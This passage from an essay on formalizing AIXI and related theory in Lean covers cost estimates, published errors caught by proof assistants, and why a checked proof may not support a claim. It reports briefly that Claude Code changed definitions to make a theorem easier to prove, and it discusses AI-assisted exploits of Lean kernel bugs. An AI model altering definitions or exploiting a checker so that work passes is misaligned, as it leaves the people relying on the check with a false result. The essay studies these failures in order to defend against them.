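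The other step is to show that the weighted sum of the shortfalls over all environments goes to zero. Each shortfall does so by assumption, but with infinitely many environments the sum might not, if the weight keeps moving to environments further down the list. Another supermartingale argument limits how much weight can move this way. For example, if μ has a starting weight of 1/4 and all environments after the first thousand have a combined starting weight of 0.0001, the chance that those later environments ever have a combined weight above 0.01 is at most 0.0001/(0.01 · 0.25), or 4 percent. Moving the cutoff further down the list makes this chance as small as one likes, and only finitely many environments come before the cutoff.

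Bounds of this kind, which hold at every step at once, are also the basis of a branch of statistics for experiments that researchers monitor as they run. *Formal-AVS* tests AI provers on 60 Lean theorems from that field. The best general-purpose model proved 22 with a single attempt at each. Aristotle, a system built for formal proof, proved 53. This suggests that specialised AI tools can already handle much of the routine work in this part of the plan.

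The theorem that AIXI learns the value of its own policy is harder to formalize with existing libraries, because the usual proof relies on Blackwell and Dubins's theorem about merging predictions, which neither Mathlib nor Isabelle appears to have. With the discount 0.95^t, a simpler argument can replace that theorem. The next 59 steps always carry 95 percent of the remaining discount weight, so it is nearly enough to show that predictions for those steps converge. Suppose the expected total relative entropy of the one-step predictions is at most 69.3, as for a source of 100 bits. Each step belongs to at most 59 of the 59-step stretches, so the expected total over all stretches is at most 59 · 69.3, or about 4,089. Because this total is finite, the prediction error on a stretch goes to zero with probability one. Using longer stretches makes the leftover weight, here 5 percent, as small as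 needed. This argument fails with a growing horizon, and someone would then have to formalize Blackwell and Dubins's theorem.

A formalization could also assume that theorem temporarily. Mayer's Lean development on copying and interleaving takes several published results as explicit hypotheses of its theorems instead of proving them. Anyone who reads such a theorem can see what it assumes, which isn't the case when a distant lemma contains a `sorry`.

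The proofs for Thompson sampling and Inq would come after this. Both need the same tools plus a good deal of theory about how each agent explores, and Inq's proof also uses the entropy of the prior.

### Computability levels

The theorems about how uncomputable AIXI is need the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how many alternating "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers are needed to define them from a computable test. Whether a program halts can be defined with one "there exists", since a program halts if there exists a step at which it stops. Whether a program halts on every input is strictly harder to decide, and defining it takes a "for all" over inputs followed by a "there exists" over steps.

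Mathlib has computable functions and the undecidability of the halting problem. Higher levels of the hierarchy require programs with access to an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers questions no program can. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) comes with a Lean development that checks several of its results. Its list of open tasks still includes the standard representation of oracle machines and the relativised limit lemma, which connects limit computability with oracles for the halting problem. Milovanov's library now has Kolmogorov complexity relative to an oracle, which may help.

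Proving that an ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable doesn't require the hierarchy. The definition of limit computability uses only ordinary programs, so it is enough to write a program and show that its guesses converge to an ε-optimal action. The hierarchy is needed for the negative results, which show that no such program exists for a stricter version of AIXI. Unlike the optimality theorems, these results also need a concrete model of programs, because they depend on a specially built universal machine.

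### Choices that change the theorem

Before any of this, someone has to choose the definitions, because the treatment of lost probability can make the Pareto theorem true or false. The example can be extended with an action d that earns 1 in X with probability 0.1 and otherwise stops the environment. In Y, d always stops the environment. If stopping counts as zero reward, d is worth 0.1 in X and 0 in Y, so b dominates it, and d's mixture value is only 0.075. Solomonoff's normalisation instead ignores environments that give no prediction and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The only percept that follows d is a reward of 1, so d is now worth 1 in the mixture, more than any other action. An agent that uses the normalised mixture would choose d, even though b is better in both environments by the original measure.

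The Pareto proof fails for a normalised mixture because the value in that mixture is no longer a weighted average of the values in the environments. Wyeth and Hutter know of no canonical way to redistribute the lost probability, and AIXI Labs lists how an ideal predictor should normalise as an open problem. Leaving the mixture unnormalised makes sense for a first formalization, since most existing theorems are about that version.

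The reward after the environment stops is a separate choice. If it is fixed at 0, adding the same number to every other reward can change which policy is best, although such a shift normally has no effect. Suppose one action ends the environment at once and another earns 0.5 at every step. The agent prefers to stay, but if 1 is subtracted from every reward before stopping, staying earns −0.5 per step and the agent prefers to stop. Wyeth and Hutter mention earlier work on this suicidal tendency in agents whose rewards are all negative. A Lean definition could make the reward after stopping an explicit parameter. The statement of each theorem would then include any assumption that this parameter is zero or that the other rewards are non-negative.

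Ties between actions matter less. If X and Y had weights of 2/3 and 1/3, actions a and b would both be worth 2/3. The Lean statement above applies to every action that satisfies `hopt`, so it needs no tie-breaking rule. Defining AIXI as a single function does require a rule, such as Hutter's alphabetical one. The optimality theorems hold under any such rule, but the computability theorems have to specify how the agent handles ties.

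### What it might cost

The best guide to how much work this would take is a project on Bruno de Finetti's theorem about exchangeable sequences. A random sequence is exchangeable if reordering its terms doesn't change the probabilities. The theorem shows that every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn each term from it independently. This makes it a theorem about mixtures, and its proof uses infinite sequences, conditional probability and martingales, as the proofs of the theorems about AIXI do.

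*Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4* (Freer, 2026) describes three separate proofs in a library of over 42,000 lines, which took three months with extensive use of Claude and GPT models. Freer's January announcement, *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem* (2026), reported about 43,500 lines and 667 theorems and lemmas. Each proof needed something that Mathlib lacked. The martingale proof, for example, needed a convergence theorem for backward martingales.

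The line count covers three proofs, so it overstates the work needed for one. According to *Exchangeability*, the project's documentation, the martingale proof has 12 files of its own and the proof with the lightest dependencies has 24. File counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that avoiding advanced theory doesn't necessarily save work. The proof with the lightest dependencies is also less general than the martingale proof, since it covers only real-valued sequences with finite variance.

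Other AI-assisted projects are smaller:

| Lean project | Lines | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| De Finetti's theorem | Over 42,000 | Three months, three proofs |
| Ilin's project | 10,445 | 10 days, 229 human prompts, about $6,300 in AI charges |
| Optimization methods | 7,384 | Ten main theorems in 22 files |
| Coin game | About 3,700 | One long collaboration with Claude Opus 4.7 |

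The figures for optimization come from *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026), and those for the coin game from *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (2026). Only Ilin (2026) fully reports what the work required. It took about 60 cents and 268,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per line of Lean, with one human prompt for every 46 lines.

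On this evidence, the theorems for finite lifetimes, up to and including Pareto optimality, might take 1,000 to 3,000 lines, fewer than the coin game took. Infinite lifetimes and the self-optimising theorem would probably bring the total to between 10,000 and 15,000 lines, about the size of Ilin's project or slightly more. At 60 cents a line, that is $6,000 to $9,000. Adding Thompson sampling, Inq and the computability results could make the project as large as Freer's and bring the cost to around $25,000. These are rough guesses, based on prices from March 2026 and comparisons only with projects that succeeded. The computability results are the most uncertain part because so much of the background theory is missing.

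Human time may cost more than AI. In the Manifund funding proposal *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, a mathematician requests at least $7,000 for two months of work, including $6,000 for salary and $400 for AI services. The proposal lists several possible subjects, including logical induction and Kosoy's work but not AIXI, and its page showed no bids.

Most of that human time would go into definitions and theorem statements. The applicant plans to write these without AI help, after seeing Claude Code change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. Short test lemmas would accompany them. For AIXI, one lemma could check that the formal definition of value gives 0.75, 0.625 and 0.525 in the three-action example. Another could show that the sum over finite histories equals the expected reward over infinite ones. Freer's project had a similar safeguard, because all three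 proofs had to reach the same intermediate result before a shared final step.

In a talk in June, Freer (2026) suggested judging AI-assisted formalization by whether it reuses Mathlib and stays maintainable, as well as whether it compiles. This is a reason to put the general parts of an AIXI formalization, such as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem and the arithmetical hierarchy, in a shared library. One possible home is Tau Ceti, a Lean library in which AI systems write and review all the mathematics, following roadmaps that people control. Its review rules include a search for trivially true statements. Contributors pay for their own AI use. A single contribution can add at most 3,000 lines, which is about the upper estimate for formalizing all the finite-lifetime theorems.

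## What errors and hidden assumptions has checking exposed?

Formalization has exposed one false theorem and one false lemma in fields related to universal intelligence, along with a possible gap in a proof and some assumptions that were missing or stronger than necessary. None of these overturns a central theorem about Solomonoff prediction. No one has yet machine-checked AIXI's theorems.

| Result | Problem | Repair | Did the main theorem survive? |
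|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic learning converges | The common version omits a condition | Restore the condition | Only with the condition |
| Polynomial error bounds for predicting with the best hypothesis | A lemma is false | Corrected bounds | Yes, in corrected form |
| Only computable sets can be read off the random strings of every machine | Possible gap in a lemma's proof | Modified construction | Yes |
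| Classes with finite VC dimension are learnable | A condition is stronger than necessary | Weaker condition | Yes, and it covers more classes |
| Basic facts about Kolmogorov complexity | They depend on the format of the input | State the format | Yes, for suitable machines |

### A convergence theorem without its boundedness condition

An actor-critic algorithm has two parts. The actor chooses actions, the critic estimates how good they are, and the actor shifts towards actions with better estimates. Neuroscientists use such algorithms to model how the brain works out which past action led to a reward. They tend to cite proofs from the mathematical literature that these algorithms converge, without rechecking that the proofs hold for the versions they use. *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* (Yang, ICML 2026) shows that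 one widely cited theorem is false as commonly restated, because the restatement omits the assumption that the learned numbers stay bounded. Without that assumption, learning can diverge.

An example with a single parameter shows how. Suppose the actor chooses a number θ and gets the reward −θ⁴/4, so the best choice is 0. The critic gives the exact slope of the reward, −θ³. At step n the actor adds 1/n times that slope to θ. These step sizes meet the usual conditions, because their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.

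| Step | θ, starting at 1 | θ, starting at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | −24 |
| 3 | 0 | 6,888 |
| 4 | 0 | about −109 billion |

The second run never recovers. Whenever θ² is at least 4n at step n, the next step at least triples the size of θ. θ² then grows at least ninefold, so it is at least 4(n + 1) at step n + 1, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

The usual comparison with a differential equation fails here. In the equation, θ moves smoothly with velocity −θ³ and approaches 0 from any starting point. The comparison is accurate only if the algorithm's steps become short. The factor 1/n makes them short if θ stays bounded, but θ can grow fast enough to offset that factor.

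Boundedness can also fail in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose the actor has two actions, with rewards 1 and 0, and picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). Expected reward always increases with θ, so an actor that follows the exact slope raises θ forever. With the same step sizes and a start at 0, θ is still below 3 after a billion steps, but it has no limit. The actor's behavior approaches the optimum, yet a theorem that θ converges would be false here. Anyone who cites a convergence theorem therefore has to show that θ stays bounded in their own model, or clip it to a fixed range.

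Yang checked a corrected statement in Lean. The development has 12 theorems with complete proofs, three deliberate counterexamples, and two theorems that depend on axioms about stochastic approximation. Yang says a companion library proves those axioms, but a reader still has to confirm that they match what the library proves.

The error in this case is in the retelling, but original proofs in this area can also contain errors. Zhang gives the example of a differential-equation proof in a 2012 analysis by Degris and colleagues, which covers actor-critic algorithms that learn about one policy while following another. Degris and colleagues later had to publish an erratum.

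### A false lemma behind a true theorem

The false lemma comes from Milovanov's work on predicting with the single best hypothesis, in the version that a journal published in 2024. It concerns randomness deficiency, which measures how badly a hypothesis P explains the data x compared with the universal semimeasure M:

$$d(x\mid P)=-\log_2 P(x)-\lceil-\log_2 M(x)\rceil .$$

A deficiency of 20 means that P gives the data about a million times less probability than M does, which is strong evidence against P. Lemma 5 is about whether later data can cancel such evidence. If a string s has deficiency D, then according to Milovanov every longer string h that begins with s satisfies

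$$d(h\mid P)\ \ge\ D-2\log_2 D+O(1).$$

For D = 1,000, the deficiency could fall by only about 20 bits, plus a constant. The lemma is true or false depending on what that constant may depend on:

- **True:** for every P there is a constant that works for all s and h.
- **False:** there is one constant that works for all P, s and h.

The printed proof establishes the first version. It builds a new semimeasure from P by increasing P's probabilities on all continuations of strings with a high deficiency. M dominates this semimeasure, but only up to a factor that depends on the length of the semimeasure's program, which has to include a program for P. The constant can therefore be as large as K(P).

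The theorem `uniformPrefixDropFalse` in the Lean library refutes the second version. A simple counterexample starts with a string r of L bits for which M(1r) is at most 2^−L. Such a string exists because there are 2^L candidates and their probabilities under M add up to at most 1. Let P assign probability 2^−L to a first bit of 1. After a 1, P assigns probability 1 to r coming next. It assigns probability 1/2 to each value of every other bit.

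After the first 1, the deficiency of P is L minus a few bits, because M(1) is a fixed positive number. After 1r, P's probability for the data is still 2^−L, but M's has fallen to 2^−L or less, so the deficiency is zero or negative. With L = 1,000, about 1,000 bits of evidence against P have disappeared, while the lemma allows a loss of only 20 plus the constant. For any constant, a large enough L violates the bound. The evidence disappears because P, after giving the first 1 a very low probability, correctly predicts 1,000 random-looking bits. Only a complicated hypothesis can do this, because its program has to contain those bits.

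Milovanov's proof of the polynomial error bound needs the second version. The proof counts how many hypotheses can be winners, meaning that they have the best score at some point along one sequence. It considers m winners of equal complexity. Under Lemma 5, each of them explains the shortest stretch of data nearly as well as the winner there. The average of a suitable group of them then scores about 2 log₂ m points better than that winner, minus the drop in deficiency that the lemma allows. Since nothing can score better than the winner on that stretch, 2 log₂ m can be at most the size of the drop. A drop of 20 bits allows about 2^10 winners. If the drop can be as large as the complexity of a hypothesis, say 1,000 bits, the limit becomes 2^500. The choice of constant determines whether this argument gives a polynomial bound or another exponential one.

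The library nevertheless proves corrected polynomial bounds. The mistake does not affect the predictor's convergence on every random sequence or its exponential error bound, because their proofs do not use Lemma 5. The June 2020 version of Milovanov's paper contains neither the lemma nor the polynomial bounds, so the mistake was introduced later, along with the improved bounds.

A later version of the paper also fixed two slips from June 2020, a missing square in one inequality and a wrong sign in an exponent. A careful reader can spot slips like these because they clash with the lines around them. The O(1) in Lemma 5, however, looks fine until the proof applies the lemma to many hypotheses at once. Lean requires the author to state where the constant comes in the order of quantifiers, which makes this kind of mistake hard to miss.

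The printed Lemma 5 fails in this library, and the library's README on Reservoir also mentions counterexamples to some published claims that connect Kolmogorov complexity with dynamical systems. The formalization of that subject follows a corrected plan of the proofs.

### A possible gap that the authors have not confirmed

Cai, Downey and colleagues (2014), in *Random Strings and Truth-Table Degrees of Turing Complete C.E. Sets*, study what a program could compute if it could look up which strings are random. They call a string random if its prefix complexity is at least its length, so the set of random strings depends on the universal machine. The program is limited to truth-table reductions, which means it must fix all its questions in advance, along with a table that gives a result for every combination of answers.

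Their Theorem 4.1 shows that for every uncomputable set X, there is a universal prefix machine whose random strings do not determine X by any truth-table reduction. Only computable sets can therefore be recovered this way from the random strings of every such machine. This is not true of plain complexity, by Kummer's theorem about the halting problem.

The proof constructs three universal machines at once, as a game between a builder and an opponent. The opponent is an ordinary universal machine that keeps producing short programs for strings, which makes those strings non-random. The builder has to copy these programs but can add others. For each reduction, the builder tries to make two of the three machines give different results, because the two results cannot both be right about X.

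By the Kraft inequality, the programs of each machine have a total weight of at most 1. The construction reserves 1/8 for the opponent and leaves 7/8 for the builder. The builder's strategy in a game works unless the opponent exceeds that game's weight limit, in which case the builder starts again. If the limit is 1/64, for example, the opponent can exceed it at most seven times. Violations of the limit in smaller games inside the main one are harder to control because they could change a result on which the three machines had agreed. Cai and colleagues therefore keep one machine out of each fight and use it to restore the old result, a method they call the "Knight and Bishop" strategy.

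Lemma 4.3 states that, for every reduction, the restarts eventually stop and the reduction then fails to compute X on at least one of the machines. The library's README says the printed proof of this lemma "appears to have a gap", but calls this "a reading not confirmed with the authors". The Lean proof uses a modified construction at that point and proves Theorem 4.1 in full, so the theorem holds even if the gap is real.

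This is weaker evidence of an error than the counterexample to Lemma 5, which proves that the lemma is false. A step that cannot be formalized as printed may be wrong, or it may leave out an argument that specialists would supply. Proofs with many restarts involve a lot of bookkeeping, and Cai and colleagues introduce theirs as "a standard finite-injury argument", which assumes that readers know how such arguments go.

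### A measurability condition stronger than necessary

Statistical learning theory studies a learner that sees labelled examples and chooses a rule from a fixed class. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set of points that its rules can label in every possible way. The field's fundamental theorem is that a class is learnable, whatever the distribution of examples, if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

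The standard proof that a finite VC dimension is enough uses a hypothetical second sample, called a ghost sample. It bounds the probability that some rule in the class does much worse on the ghost sample than on the training sample. This assumes that the event is measurable, so that it has a probability. The event for a single rule normally is measurable, but for an uncountable class the event is an uncountable union of these single-rule events, which need not be measurable.

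Textbook proofs have often left this assumption unstated, although specialists have had conditions to deal with it for decades. In 2024 Krapp and Wirth made it explicit by requiring certain functions to be Borel measurable. Borel sets are those built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, proves that the standard argument still works if the event is merely null-measurable, meaning that it differs from a Borel set only within a set of probability zero.

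To show that the two conditions differ, Gupta uses a set A of real numbers that is analytic but not Borel. An analytic set is the projection of a Borel set from a higher dimension to a lower one. The class contains the rule that labels everything 0 and, for each a in A, the rule that labels only the point a as 1. Its VC dimension is 1, because no rule labels two points as 1.

Suppose the correct label is always 0, and the training sample and ghost sample each have a single point, x and y respectively. Some rule labels x correctly and y incorrectly exactly when y is in A and differs from x. If the set of such pairs (x, y) were Borel, then fixing x at a number outside A would give a Borel set of y values. That set is A, which is not Borel, so the event fails the Borel condition. The event is still analytic, and every analytic set is null-measurable, so it has a probability and the proof still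 works.

The website of Gupta's Lean library, *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, overstates this result by describing it as "correcting Krapp-Wirth 2024". Gupta's own paper calls Krapp and Wirth's condition sufficient, so their theorem still holds, and the new result shows that a weaker condition is enough. Gupta's formal version of their condition also covers gaps in only one direction, while Krapp and Wirth consider both. The new result still assumes that the correct labelling is measurable and that the rules have a well-behaved list of parameters.

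Gupta credits Lean with forcing the theorem to the right level of generality. Lean defines the two conditions separately, as `MeasurableSet` and `NullMeasurableSet`, and a lemma about one does not automatically apply to the other. Once the event was only null-measurable, Gupta had to rework the part of the proof that integrates over it. But people had found the underlying problem long before anyone used a proof assistant on it.

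Solomonoff prediction and AIXI avoid this difficulty because there are only countably many programs. The event that some hypothesis in the mixture does badly is therefore a countable union of events, which is measurable whenever each of those events is.

### Theorems that depend on the input format

Catt acknowledges that the HOL4 invariance theorem does not cover universal machines that fail the condition `univM`, which specifies how a machine reads its input. In a pen-and-paper proof, an author can write "fix a universal machine" without addressing this further. Even Li and Vitányi's textbook uses "universal" without giving its own precise definition.

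The missing detail has larger effects on conditional complexity, where the machine also receives some information y. Any machine that satisfies `univM` can be changed to require an extra 0 at the front of every program and to run forever on any input that begins with 1. The new machine still satisfies `univM`, and the complexity of every string rises by exactly one bit. But in the HOL4 format, the input begins with a 1 whenever y is non-empty. The new machine then never produces output, so every string has infinite conditional complexity given any non-empty y.

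On this machine, extra information makes every string impossible to describe, even though it should never make a string much harder to describe, since a program can ignore it. Catt therefore notes that conditional complexity is guaranteed to be finite only for particular kinds of universal machine or under a further assumption. The HOL4 theorems about conditional complexity are correct for the machines they specify, but one can't assume they hold for every machine that satisfies `univM`.

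The format also causes the extra term 2|x| in the HOL4 bound on the complexity of a pair. For a random string of 1,000 bits paired with a copy of itself, the HOL4 bound is about 3,000 bits, while the textbook bound would be close to 1,020. Both bounds are true, but a later proof that relies on the sharper one could not use the HOL4 theorem. Catt's more compact format would fix this, but the proofs would have to be redone.

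### Why these cases give no error rate

Catt and Norrish found that most of the proofs they took from the literature worked when formalized. Their experience is not directly comparable with Milovanov's, because they formalized basic results that textbooks have presented for decades, which gave many readers the chance to find mistakes. Lemma 5, by contrast, came from a recent paper and was used only to prove that paper's last two theorems.

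People also find errors without proof assistants. *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, the announcement of the 2025 paper on the grain of truth problem, includes an erratum that says the proof of Theorem 45 should not include the words "with O-access". Those words wrongly give a program in the proof access to O, the reflective oracle. In a proof assistant, programs with and without an oracle would normally have different definitions, and whoever writes the proof would have to choose one.

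*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports more serious mistakes. While extending their earlier article, its authors found errors in their own proofs and in an older paper on which one of their methods relied. One error was to apply Hoeffding's inequality to dependent variables. For 1,000 independent tosses of a fair coin, the inequality implies that the chance of the share of heads being at least 0.4 away from one half is below 10^−138. If all 1,000 numbers record the same toss, the share is always 0 or 1, so the chance is 100 percent. The authors caught this error by rereading. They rewrote the article completely and kept only parts of the original proof strategies. Lean would have rejected the step, because a Lean version of the inequality has independence as an explicit hypothesis.

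These cases cannot be turned into an error rate, partly because it is unclear what to count. In Milovanov's later version, one of the five numbered lemmas (20 percent) is false in the form the proof needs. Two of the five new theorems about the predictor (40 percent) relied on that lemma, but both survive in corrected form, so the rate would be zero if we counted only theorems that could not be corrected. The case of Krapp and Wirth would count as an error according to the library's website but as a generalization according to Gupta's paper.

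The sample is also far from random. People formalize a result because it is famous, because they need it, or because they already suspect a problem. A refutation makes a good paper, while a proof that passes may appear only as a library entry. Formalizers may also fill small gaps without recording them, or abandon a difficult proof without publishing anything. The preference for publishing refutations raises the apparent error rate and the unrecorded repairs lower it, but nobody knows by how much.

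Counting only what proof assistants reject would also miss errors like the one in Li's continuity axiom, which a kernel would accept. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to draw theorems at random from the literature, decide beforehand what counts as an error, and report every attempt to formalize them, including failed ones.

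## How far should a successful check raise confidence in a theory?

How much a successful check should raise confidence in a theory depends on how much of the doubt was about the proofs. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, so nobody could have accepted it just by reading it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which added a lot of confidence. Checking the proofs about AIXI would add little, because most are short enough for a specialist to follow and the theory's critics seldom dispute them. The critics doubt that the theorems are about anything a real agent could be or should imitate.

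A machine-checked theorem supports a claim about the world only if six conditions hold. The kernel must be sound, the proof must use no unsafe axioms, and it must be possible for all the theorem's hypotheses to hold at once. The formal statement must also match the informal one, the hypotheses must be true of whatever the claim is about, and the claim must follow from the theorem.

### Is the kernel sound?

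In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which predicts that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a missing check on one kind of type definition. The same gap allowed a proof of any statement, true or false. According to Lean's release notes (2026), even comparator, a tool that compares a submitted theorem with a trusted statement, did not protect against it. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report.

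An independent kernel called nanoda did not have this gap, but a week-old version of it accepted the proof because of a different bug. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still help, since the false proof needed a bug in each kernel. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more doubtful, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel. If two kernels with unrelated bugs each accepted one bad proof in a thousand, both would accept only one in a million, but that calculation does not apply to a proof that fits both bugs, as the false proof did.

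AI models have made the problem more urgent, because they are good at finding such bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI agent exploit one without being explicitly told to try. Breitner nevertheless created con-leche, a kernel with a proof of its own soundness, which Claude wrote under close supervision. As de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory is inconsistent. This guarantee could still fail if there are bugs in the official kernel, which checked the soundness proof, or in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce the compiler risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

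The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through most of these checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results from the first day. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. The version of con-leche that came with Lean could neither accept nor reject the proof because it did not support one kind of type in it, so Sutherland used a newer version. By the next day, the official kernel had also accepted the exported proof. An undetected kernel error is now about the least likely way for this theorem to be wrong.

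### Are the axioms and hypotheses safe?

A sound kernel accepts any statement that follows from the axioms, and if the axioms contradict each other, every statement does. *Formal verification of the Intmax protocol in Lean*, a proof about a cryptocurrency payment system, openly takes this risk by adding an axiom that anything computationally infeasible is also false. Cryptographers call a task computationally infeasible if no realistic computer could finish it.

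A hash function condenses data of any length into a short fingerprint. If finding two inputs with the same fingerprint is infeasible, the axiom implies that no such inputs exist. But some must exist, because there are twice as many 257-bit inputs as 256-bit fingerprints. The developers acknowledge that the axiom makes the system inconsistent. They kept it out of Lean's automated reasoning and used it as little as they could.

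Lean's acceptance of this proof is therefore, by itself, no reason to believe the theorem. Confidence depends on people reading the proof and confirming that it uses the axiom only where a cryptographer would accept it. A safer theorem would omit the axiom and conclude that any successful attack produces two inputs with the same fingerprint.

Software can catch added axioms. *SafeVerify* compares two compiled files, one with the intended statements and one with the submitted proofs. It runs the submission through the kernel again, checks that the statements and definitions match, and rejects any proof that needs more than the three standard axioms, so it would reject the Intmax proof. But if a definition in the file of intended statements depends on a `sorry`, SafeVerify lets the submission supply its own version. In a theorem about agents, someone who could fill in the definition of value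 might set every value to zero, which would make every policy optimal.

SafeVerify also does not recheck imported files by default. For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland compared all 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies. This rules out a proof that works only because someone altered a definition in the library.

Milovanov's library of algorithmic information theory has an audit script that, according to Reservoir, searches for `sorry` and other forbidden constructs, builds the library, checks the axioms, and tests whether modules work when imported together. The counterexamples to published claims are in a separate library, which the release check also builds but the main library does not import. These checks protect against unfinished proofs and hidden axioms, but they cannot detect a theorem with the wrong hypotheses.

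A theorem's hypotheses can make a checked proof as misleading as its axioms can. Suppose a theorem begins, "Let p be a computable predictor that converges on every computable sequence." No predictor meets both conditions, though each sounds reasonable, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. The theorem would be true whatever its conclusion, and SafeVerify would accept a valid proof of it, even though it applies to no predictor.

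The remedy is a short lemma that gives an example that satisfies all the hypotheses, and it has to be an example people care about. An agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies Li's printed axioms for expected utility, but a theorem about that agent is worthless.

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, begins with a misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean version is that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The mistake is harmless because nobody will be able to prove the statement.

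A misstatement that is easy to prove does more damage. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The Lean version requires only that the sum minus the target equal 0, using subtraction of natural numbers, which never goes below 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every even target from 6 upwards. For a target of 20, for example, 6 − 20 counts as 0. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, but 3 + 3 equalled only one of the 999,998 targets that Karazoupis tested with ordinary arithmetic.

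Less dramatic mismatches are common. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these (13 percent), the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary. A reader who took "checked in Lean" to mean that the main result had been checked would be wrong about these papers.

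The Riemann hypothesis is a favorable case because Mathlib already contained the statement, as a two-line definition that Sutherland reproduces. The hypothesis is that every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part ½, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition also excludes s = 1, because Lean has to give the zeta function a value there, although it has none in ordinary mathematics. Experts had vetted this definition before anyone had a proof. The community then put it in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

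Xena describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in the Tau Ceti library. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. The classification is a complete list, so a wrong definition of one group would probably make the theorem false and therefore unprovable.

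Theorems about AIXI offer less protection of this kind. If a definition of "environment" accidentally left out half of the environments, AIXI would still be Bayes-optimal and Pareto optimal over the rest, and the proofs would still be valid. A statement about a single environment with a known answer, such as the coin game with a best guess of 1, would be a better test. Wide use also helps expose mistakes in a definition, but nobody has yet built as much on a Lean definition of AIXI as on the central definitions in Mathlib. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, so a mistake in one of the central definitions has many chances to show up.

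Even when the formal theorem matches the intended claim, checking it does not establish that the proof in the accompanying paper is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down does not correspond to the written proof. The AI that wrote the Lean code only had to reach the same conclusion, and could use a different argument. The mismatch matters to someone who wants to reuse the written argument, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

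Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder for a computer than the halting problem, so no single algorithm can always succeed. A person can still compare one statement with its Lean version, which is what checking the fidelity of a single theorem requires.

### Do the assumptions hold, and does the conclusion follow?

Solomonoff's theorem assumes that a computable process generates the data. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". It is hard to judge whether all physical processes are computable.

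A different theorem can sometimes avoid the assumption. If a predictor's loss at each step is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that arrived, a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it with starting weight w by at most log₂(1/w) bits. This follows from dominance alone and holds for every sequence, including those that no program can generate. In the earlier example with three hypotheses and the data 1011, the coin with a ¾ chance of a 1 had a starting weight of ¼. Its total loss is 3.25 bits and the mixture's is 4.12, a difference of 0.87 bits, which is within the limit of 2.

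The theorem now guarantees predictions nearly as good as those of any computable predictor, whatever the world is like. The assumption that only computable competitors matter has replaced the assumption about nature, and it is easier to defend because people can only use computable methods.

Claims can become broader in the remaining step, from the theorem to an informal conclusion. Spivack's *Toward a New Science of Self-Referential Systems* presents a research programme with Lean proofs that use no custom axioms, and draws conclusions about AI, consciousness and physics. It concludes, for example, that no sufficiently expressive AI system can fully verify itself and that current AI architectures fall short of genuine agency.

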